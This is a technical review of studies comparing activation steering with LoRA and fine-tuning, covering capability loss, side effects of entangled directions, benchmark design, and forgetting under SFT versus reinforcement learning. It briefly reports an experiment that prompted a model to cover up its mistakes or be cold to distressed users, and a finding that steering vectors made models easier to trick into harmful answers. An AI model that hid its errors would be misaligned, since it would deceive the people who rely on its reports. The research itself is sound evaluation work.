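Xu and colleagues changed two open chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways: a steering vector in one middle layer, a LoRA on one weight matrix, and ordinary fine-tuning confined to that matrix (a "local weight update"). They trained each kind of change on answers showing psychopathic attitudes, power-seeking, or one of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They also built difference-of-means steering vectors, and multiplied every change by a range of positive and negative strengths.

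All three types gave similar curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as strength increased in either direction, and eventually levelled off. In some cases, weak steering raised utility slightly.

On this evidence, steering and weight changes both damage a model's capabilities when pushed too hard. But for several reasons, we can't conclude that they do equal damage in practice.

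The utility score is the combined probability the model assigns to two reference answers, not a measure of benchmark performance. If steering makes the model write an equally good review in different words, utility falls without any loss of capability. Conversely, supervised training on the positive answers makes them more probable, so it can raise utility without improving any skill. Long answers are also a problem, because even a fluent model assigns a tiny probability to any particular 50-word text. Xu and colleagues offer the option of averaging the loss over tokens, but the sum of the two terms is then no longer a probability and can exceed 1.

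The sweep also runs LoRA at multipliers that developers seldom use. A trained LoRA normally runs at a multiplier of 1, the value at which training optimised it, and a developer learns little about the product from its behaviour at several times that strength. Steering has no built-in setting, so an operator has to choose one and can choose badly. A fair comparison would use the LoRA at 1 and the vector at whatever strength gives the same preference score. The published curves instead plot both scores against the multiplier, and a multiplier of 3 means different things for a vector and a LoRA. The two methods' curves can therefore have the same shape even if one method loses much more capability at an equal target effect.

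### Evidence about the region

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the region more directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and found that the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one day's average to another's, either straight across or around the fitted loop.

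Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts through the middle of the loop. If the days lay on a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, almost equally far from every day. On such paths, the model's probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day. The probability moved smoothly from day to day when steering followed the loop. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs on the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs. Both paths start and end at the same natural activations, so the effect at the end is the same and the extra distortion comes from the route. This is good support for the region account, though the tasks are far narrower than conversation. The straight path is also the shorter one, so the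 distortion depends on more than the length of the push.

Some steering vectors change activations far more than a natural change in the prompt does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and compared the activations with those from a version with shuffled answers. The difference is the natural change between doing the task and failing to pick it up. They then tried to restore the task on the shuffled prompts with a steering vector. A vector the size of the natural change did almost nothing. The vector that worked was 26 times the size of the median natural change in Llama and 77 times in Qwen, where the task was to change verbs from present to past.

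At full size, the vectors achieved 82% of the reference effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, where the reference was copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. Vectors that large very probably moved the activations out of their ordinary region, yet they still changed the answer as intended, so a vector's success is not evidence that the activations remain in that region. Shih and colleagues picked these two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

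Not all the evidence requires a region. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar damage curve without one. They analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly, and they measure damage by cross-entropy, the average loss on the word that actually comes next. For a difference-of-means vector at small strengths, they prove that the rise in cross-entropy is

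$$\Delta \text{CE}(m) \approx c\,m^2$$

where $c$ depends on how unevenly the vector favours some next words over others. Halving the strength therefore cuts the cost to a quarter, while on the straight part of Xu and colleagues' curve it only halves the gain in preference. Gentle steering is cheap for this reason. But so is gentle fine-tuning. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest loss it can have, so any smooth change to it, including a LoRA scaled up from zero, starts with a cost that grows as the square.

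At high strengths, the damage levels off because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the output. Once the steering vector dwarfs everything else in the stream, only the vector remains after the rescaling, and the model predicts the same words whatever the prompt. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the likeliest next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the rise from zero and the plateau in all eleven real models they tested, using a million tokens of web text. At the plateau, the model has stopped responding to its input, so a flat stretch there doesn't show that the damage is under control.

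### Entangled directions

Xu and colleagues assume that the push has no direct effect on utility, which rules out the other explanation, entanglement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is that two features are entangled if their directions are not at right angles. Suppose that warmth lies along $(1, 0)$ and flattery along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Pushing the activation 2 units toward warmth also moves it $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ units toward flattery. This happens even when the activation stays well inside the ordinary region and the text stays fluent.

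Removing the overlap before steering helps only partly. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried this, with warmth and sycophancy as its motivating example. Even after the correction, it found almost no training examples that counted as warm without also being sycophantic. Some of the overlap comes from the text that people write, so no choice of axes will remove it.

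*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of these effects. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They ran each of those vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, for about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

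The researchers capped each vector's strength below the point where the text degenerated, so the results mostly reflect entanglement between behaviours rather than degraded output. Even with this cap, steering one behaviour shifted another in between a third and a half of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were far larger. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for taking initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions barely moved the scores, even at several times the usual strength.

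Ong and colleagues report side effects over each vector's whole range of usable strengths, not per point of target effect, so a vector with many side effects may simply be a powerful one. Many of the side effects also overlap. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variation. The scores also depend on the judge. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings agreed closely enough to pass the team's own test on only four.

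### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues tested whether an operator could predict these side effects without steering the model. The usual method is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two steering vectors, on the assumption that vectors separated by a small angle affect each other's behaviours. The best of several versions of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit.

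Part of the reason is that similarity, measured by the angle between two directions, is symmetric, but the effects of steering can be opposite. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a clear effect both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction later layers use to detect it. Suppose the thoroughness vector is $(1, 0)$ and the uncertainty vector is $(0, 1)$, while later layers detect thoroughness along $(1, -1)$ and uncertainty along $(1, 1)$. The dot product of each vector with each detection direction gives the vector's effect on that behaviour.

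| Steer toward | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosed uncertainty | −1 | +1 |

The two steering vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, and an operator relying on similarity would expect them not to interact. Symmetry can't be the whole problem, since most of the mutual pairs agreed in sign. Similarity also ignores how the layers in between change a steering vector's effect.

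The forecasting method deals with both. For each behaviour $j$, Ong and colleagues trained a detector $r_j$ to predict the judge's score from activations a few layers after the steering point. They also trained a matrix $W$ to predict those later activations from the earlier ones. Both used fewer than 2,100 ordinary, unsteered answers per model. The forecast effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

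$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The method correctly predicted the sign of 68% to 78% of the effects in the tenth it forecast to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% of its own top tenth right, according to the paper's appendix, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error on each model. The method's advantage is clearer when it ranks all the side effects of a vector, where its correlation with the measured ranking was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain similarity. How easily a behaviour shifts in general is a better guide to the size of an effect. Operators can therefore use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to check first, but they still need to check them.

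### From side effects to lost ability

A change in tone or initiative isn't a loss of capability, and Ong and colleagues did not set their models exams. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, make the connection. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that the operator did not mean to touch. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, it equals

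$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\,(x - h)$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions matter. In practice they compute it from activations on general text, so a move costs more along directions that the model uses heavily. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this quantity had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Stronger steering would raise the one and lower the other whatever the mechanism, so the correlation doesn't prove that entanglement did the harm. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) likewise links capability losses to overlap with directions that matter for capability.

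Nguyen and colleagues provide a better argument with COAST, a method that minimises the quantity by reaching a required alignment with the target direction while avoiding heavily used directions. At the same success rate, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain vector addition. Some of that gain may come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which plain addition doesn't do. But COAST also preserved performance while steering more successfully than a method that fixes the length and ignores the other directions.

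This result is hard to explain with the region account. Heavily used directions are roughly the ones along which ordinary activations vary most, so steering along them should be the easiest way to stay inside the region, yet COAST avoids them and does less damage. Both mechanisms may well be real, and entanglement may dominate under gentle steering while departure from the region dominates under stronger steering. No experiment here separates them cleanly.

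Some of the damage comes from the choice of vector rather than from steering itself. *FishBack* (2026) chooses its steering vector by estimating how each direction would alter the output, then compares methods at the same change in the target concept. In GPT-2 Small, CAA disturbed the rest of the output 1.42 times as much as FishBack in the median case, and the single-pair vectors of Turner and colleagues disturbed it 6.52 times as much. FishBack kept an advantage in the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. The result of a comparison between steering and fine-tuning can therefore depend on which steering vector the experimenters use.

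## Benchmark scores under steering

Published effects of steering on benchmark scores range from no change to a drop of more than 40 points. Much of that range seems to come from choices experimenters make before testing, above all the steering strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied this choice for CAA by fixing the acceptable loss first and then looking for the largest change in behaviour within that limit.

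### Choosing a strength under a loss budget

Raj steered four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) toward and away from the seven behaviours in the original CAA paper. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The behaviour score is the probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour when it must choose between two answers. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering changed this score most, without considering capability.

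At that layer, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and ran three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). A strength passed if the loss on every test stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is stricter than applying it to the measured loss. Raj then chose the passing strength with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no other passing strength was useful, and retested that setting unchanged on new questions.

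A strength of 1 can be a gentle push in one model and a violent one in another, because the residual stream is much longer (as a vector) in some models and layers than in others. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength:

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $m_\ell$ is the length of the steering vector at layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. (Raj rescales the seven vectors at each layer to their average length, so they all have the same $m_\ell$.) For example, a vector of length 4 at strength 1.5 gives a push of length 6. The relative strength of that push is 0.2 in a layer where the stream's average length is 30, but only 0.05 where it is 120. Relative strength makes the size of a push comparable across models, but pushes of equal relative strength can do different amounts of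 damage, because the damage also depends on the direction of the push.

| Loss budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Kept both effect and budget on retest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) stayed within budget on all three tests. Some of the failures are probably statistical. If steering changed 120 of 1,500 answers, 60 for the better and 60 for the worse, accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change would be more than a point below zero. Raj acknowledges this problem. The 37.5% therefore means that a developer who promises to lose less than a point will have trouble proving it with tests of this size, not that CAA usually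 lowers accuracy by more than a point.

Across the 109 different nonzero settings that Raj selected under the three budgets, the average gain on new questions was 0.124, enough to raise the probability of the relevant answer from 50% to about 62%. The average was 0.168 for Llama 2 and 0.081 for Qwen. These gains are moderate, and they may understate what CAA can do within the same budgets, since a layer chosen with capability in mind might have reduced capability less.

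Raj also used three kinds of control vector to check that the gains came from the learned direction and not from disturbing the model in general. The first were random directions of the same length. The second came from the same examples, after Raj randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. The third, and most demanding, were random directions scaled until they changed the model's outputs on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did, measured by KL divergence. None of the three averaged a gain above 0.014 in any model.

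The last of these controls compares CAA with a random push that disturbs unrelated prompts equally. CAA changed the target behaviour far more. One could test a LoRA the same way, but this study includes no fine-tuned model.

### Losses outside the budget

The 3-point budget limited losses only on the three tests it covered. When Raj ran the settings chosen under that budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its working, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss on their own. But the average fall is equivalent to more than six of the 64 problems, and the losses tended to be larger at higher relative strength.

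On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict the next token, rose by an average of 6.63%. This rise was closely linked to relative strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

In some cases the target effect also shrank or vanished when the models wrote free-text answers, which a language model judged on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering moved the sycophancy score in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when Raj steered against it and 2.77 when Raj steered toward it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer who subtracted the hallucination vector could therefore make the model somewhat worse at mathematics and also slightly more prone to hallucinate. The multiple-choice tests Raj used to select the settings did not reveal this.

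### Automatic feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. It tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a change to the model's activations. Auto Steer relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds the features that differ between them, and determines how strongly to activate each one.

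Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 requests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They compared steering with adding the request to the prompt, and asked the models to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored each response for the requested behaviour and for coherence, both out of 5.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
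| 8B | None | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both together | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both together | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The headline drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare steering with prompting. Compared with the untouched models, steering lowered scores by 18 and 12 points. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance, which is sensible advice for a user who can't tolerate wrong answers. But prompting raised the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02, so the 70B result provides little evidence about whether prompting lowers benchmark scores less than steering for the same change in behaviour.

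The 8B results are less favourable to Auto Steer. When Sprejer and colleagues combined it with a prompt, the behaviour score rose about twice as much as under Auto Steer alone, and the model lost fewer benchmark points. The change in behaviour therefore can't explain all the points lost under Auto Steer alone.

The averages also cover two different situations. Exam answers are already professional and analytical, so requests for similar styles left little to change, and accuracy stayed fairly high (for example, 60.8% on the 8B model for "diplomatic"). The original answers had almost no humour or emotion, with scores near 1. Auto Steer typically raised such scores to between 4 and 5, and accuracy on the 8B model fell to 32.2% for humour and 33.3% for emotion. Steering toward an educational style reduced accuracy to 24.7%, the level expected from guessing.

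### Where the gap comes from

Raj discarded any setting that exceeded the allowed loss on the three protected tests, so the small losses on those tests are partly a result of the design. The study shows how much CAA can change behaviour within that limit, but not how much a larger change would reduce capabilities. Sprejer and colleagues used only the default strength, as most customers would, and they point out that a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. Since damage grows with strength, some of the difference between the studies must come from comparing a tuned setting with an untuned one. It is impossible to say how much, because Sprejer and colleagues do not report how strongly they steered relative to the size of the activations.

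*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models with vectors for five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, and measures the effect on a questionnaire about moral values. It uses the same kind of relative strength as Raj. At a relative strength of 0.2, none of 11 models lost more than 2.25 points on 2,000 MMLU questions. At 0.4, the largest loss was 5.2 points. The losses would probably have been larger if the steering had been applied to more than the last token of each prompt.

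Auto Steer changes several features at once, but the number of features would not by itself explain a larger loss. When software adds ten features to the same activation, the later layers receive only their sum, which is one vector. Ten features can therefore do more harm than one if the sum is longer or points in a worse direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tests this by adding up ten features per moral concern and scaling the sum to the same length as the ordinary vector. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at a relative strength of 0.2, the ordinary vectors lowered benchmark scores by at most 0.6 points and the summed features by about 3.4. In the three other models, the summed features lowered scores by no more than 1.3 points. The summed features also had a stronger effect on the questionnaire than the ordinary vectors in 17 of 20 comparisons, so the extra loss may just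 result from steering the target behavior more strongly.

Length, position and the form of the test seem to matter more. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers models to answer from a passage that contradicts what they remember. It compares SPARE, an earlier method that changes many features, with a method that changes about ten features selected to strengthen one another. On Gemma-2-9B, the two methods had nearly the same intended effect on a set of invented passages, so their side effects can be compared.

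| Steering of Gemma-2-9B | Answers from the passage | MMLU, last prompt token steered | GSM8K, last prompt token steered | MMLU, every token steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 69.6% |
| SPARE, many features | 60.4% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 23.0% |
| Eight selected features | 61.4% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 67.1% |

Steering only the last token of the prompt did little or no harm to MMLU scores with either method, but SPARE lowered the GSM8K score by almost ten points. When the same vectors were applied to every token, SPARE failed completely and the model produced fragments of web addresses, while steering with the eight features led to a loss of only 2.5 points. The strengths had been chosen for steering a single token, so steering every token was a much stronger intervention than either method was meant for.

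The contrast between MMLU and GSM8K in this table closely resembles the one in Raj's results, where settings selected to lose little on multiple choice lost 10 points in written mathematics. Sprejer and colleagues also found a large loss on MMLU when they made their models write before answering. A longer answer gives a model more chances to make an error, and each error becomes part of the input for later tokens. Mathematics is also a different skill from recalling facts, so GSM8K alone can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of the subject. Still, the gap between 3 points and 20 is probably due more to steering strength and answer format than to a fundamental difference between CAA and feature steering, though no study has varied these factors one at a time.

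### Steering only past a boundary

An operator can check each activation first and steer only those that need correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier to distinguish activations in good answers from those in bad ones. The classifier provides a steering direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$. An activation $h$ is steered only if its position along that direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$, is less than $m$.

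Herbster and colleagues tried two rules for what happens then. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the activation to a fixed destination $s$ on the good side:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v$$

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves it in proportion to how far past the boundary it was:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the activation moves to its mirror image across the boundary. The next table shows where three activations would end up with a boundary at 0, a constant push of 4 and a fixed destination of 5.

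| Starting position | Constant push | Fixed destination | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Neither conditional rule changes the first activation. The two rules differ most on the second, which is barely on the wrong side. The mirror rule moves it by 1, and the fixed-destination rule moves it by 5.5.

To test the rules, Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B hidden instructions to cover up its mistakes or to be cold toward users in distress, then used steering to counteract the instructions. A judge scored the answers out of 100 for honesty or compassion. Under normal instructions, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

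| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Constant push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Fixed destination | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With the mirror rule, the score stayed within about 3 points of the original in both cases. Under honesty steering, the fixed destination lowered it by 16 points, more than the constant push did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the position of the honesty boundary in Llama. The activations of ordinary, harmless text sat near or below that boundary, so the rule treated exam questions as dishonest and corrected them. The worked example shows why this lowered the score much more with the fixed destination than with the mirror rule, since the fixed destination gives a large push even to a harmless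 activation just past the boundary. The problem did not recur in Qwen3.6-27B, where the fixed destination raised honesty from 31 to 66 and lowered the MMLU score by about half a point.

The mirror rule also had the smallest target effect on Llama, even at the highest strength that Herbster and colleagues tried, so its capability loss at an honesty score of 75 is unknown. The compassion results are better evidence for conditional steering because the effects are closer together. The fixed destination scored 3 points lower than the constant push on compassion and lost about 3 points less on MMLU. The Qwen results are clearer evidence, since the two conditional rules raised compassion to 77 and 78, against 71 for the constant push, and kept MMLU within about 2.5 points of the baseline, while the constant push lowered it.

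A third test, with instructions to insult people, points the same way. On Llama, the constant push and the fixed destination restored civility to nearly the same level, 85 and 83 out of 100. Herbster and colleagues then had a judge compare steered answers to ordinary requests with unsteered ones, where a win rate of 50% means no loss. The constant push won 6% of the time at the strength that restored civility, and the fixed destination won between 44% and 51% across all its strengths. (They measured civility and win rates at slightly different layers, so the match is approximate.)

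Conditional steering gives a vector some of the selectivity that a trained LoRA can learn, and it depends on its training data in the same way. The honesty boundary came from 50 scenarios in which a model had to admit a mistake, none of which resembles an exam. MMLU mainly measures how often conditional steering acts by mistake, because it isn't supposed to act on exam questions. A rule that never activated on those questions would leave the score unchanged, however much knowledge the model lost when the rule did activate. The judge's coherence scores, between 87 and 95 out of 100 in the Llama tests above, do cover text produced with steering active, but they measure the quality of the prose, not its factual accuracy.

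### What MMLU can and cannot detect

Many experimenters run MMLU without letting the model write anything. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes the usual procedure, which is to run the question through the model once, compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, and count the most probable letter as the answer. A model might give the right letter a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. Steering it with a vector for a whimsical persona might shift most of this probability to openings like "Well" or "Once", leaving 4% on the right letter and 2% on each of the others. The steered model would almost never begin with the right letter, but its MMLU score would not change, because the right letter would still be the most probable of the four.

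So a steady score of this kind is decent evidence that the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones, and the test does catch severe damage, such as SPARE's fall to 23%. But a steady score is poor evidence that a steered persona will give users correct answers, which someone building a cheerful tutor needs to know.

Asking for written reasoning closes this loophole but creates other problems. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so their scores don't distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to state the answer clearly. They report that the responses without a marked answer were mostly incoherent. Either failure would serve a user badly, but the two need different fixes. One of their 14 steering requests was to be misleading and ambiguous, which makes it unclear whether a wrong answer under that request is a side effect or the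 intended effect.

A benchmark can also only reveal lost capabilities if the model scores well above chance before steering. One of the 11 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 26.45% before any steering, when guessing would get 25%. The model is newer and larger, so it is very unlikely to know so little, and the letter-scoring method probably failed to read its answers. Its loss of less than a point under steering is therefore not evidence that steering preserved its capabilities.

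Even when it is run well, MMLU tests only one kind of ability. In Raj's study, HellaSwag often came closest to exceeding the budget for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have allowed stronger settings than the budget permitted. MMLU is even less informative about safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found MMLU scores almost unchanged under vectors that made models easier to trick into harmful answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a broader set of tests, plotting losses on MMLU, mathematics, language understanding and instruction-following against how strongly the steered concept shows in the text.

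## How fine-tuning causes forgetting

Steering lowers benchmark scores, but this counts against it only if fine-tuning lowers them less for the same change in behaviour. The belief that fine-tuning lowers them a lot goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 with RLHF. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss known as the alignment tax.

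Ouyang and colleagues also found that they could greatly reduce the losses in performance by mixing in updates during RLHF that made text from GPT-3's original training data more probable. People liked the answers just as much. A heavier penalty on KL divergence from the starting model worked less well. Li, Patel and colleagues used a similar mixing method when they compared steering with fine-tuning. A study that compares steering with fine-tuning on the new examples alone is therefore using a weaker baseline than OpenAI had in 2022.

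### Answers lost and answers gained

Later training recipes seem to cause less forgetting than the reputation of the "alignment tax" suggests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from, on 12 public benchmarks. They compared results question by question because a total score can hide forgetting. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after training, it may still have lost 12 correct answers and gained 12 others.

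Some of those changes are luck. With $k$ answer options, and accuracies $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ before and after training, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - \bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - \bar a_{\text{post}})$$

and subtract it from the measured share. In the example, with four options, 30 wrong answers before training imply about 10 lucky ones. The formula expects 30% of those to be wrong afterwards, so the adjusted loss is 12 minus 3, or 9 points. The correction is probably too small. If the model still doesn't know those 10 answers, it will guess wrong on seven or eight of them, and the true loss is nearer 4 or 5.

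| Model | Training | Answers lost (points) | Answers gained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | General instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a raw text predictor | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| LIMO 32B | Reasoning, small dataset | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | Further reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 |
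| OpenThinker3 7B | Reasoning, large mixed dataset | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Large dataset of code | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large dataset of mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |

After general instruction tuning, models gained slightly more correct answers than they lost, but the balance varied a good deal by subject. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.3 points and gained 19.3 in mathematics, but lost 25.3 and gained 3.9 in the category Harmon and colleagues call culture. That category has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is a poor measure of culture in general. Bigger models usually lost less. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model lost 13.0 points after instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-parameter one lost 8.4.

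INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that extra training barely changed the model, yet it lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. The models wrote out sampled answers, so the same model could answer a question differently on another run.

Part of the apparent forgetting in the two specialised models at the bottom of the table probably has another cause. OpenMath2 lost 17.1 points on mathematics questions and gained only 6.9, and it is hard to believe that so much training in mathematics made it that much worse at mathematics. A model trained on one style of answer may stop giving answers in the format the test requires. Harmon and colleagues saw this in models trained to reason about code, which either failed to give the letter of an option when the options were numbers or put the answer inside a Python program.

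### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Two controlled experiments found a large difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues pool the two methods because both produced similar patterns in their data, but their models came from different laboratories and had different training data and starting points, which makes them a poor basis for comparing training methods.

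Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they used the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt, then makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

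Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using different settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average score on six unrelated benchmarks. This gave a trade-off curve for each method, which studies of steering usually lack. Under reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores stayed almost flat as accuracy on the new task improved. Under SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in the benchmark scores.

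*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference in larger models. The researchers trained models on instruction-following, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They measured forgetting as the average drop on a mathematics test, two safety tests and the two tasks not used for training.

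| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

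On Countdown, reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing, so it was better however gains are weighed against losses. The comparison is less clear on instruction following because SFT gained more there.

SFT also made Llama worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, a judge preferred Llama's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After SFT on Countdown the figure was 0.0%, and after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%. The loss from SFT was far larger than the losses in the instruction-tuned models that Harmon and colleagues tested. The most likely reason is the narrow training data, since commercial instruction tuning covers many kinds of request. A lower learning rate (the size of each training step) made SFT forget less, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

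### Why training on a model's own answers changes it less

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and changes how often it gives them. Researchers call the model's own answers on-policy data.

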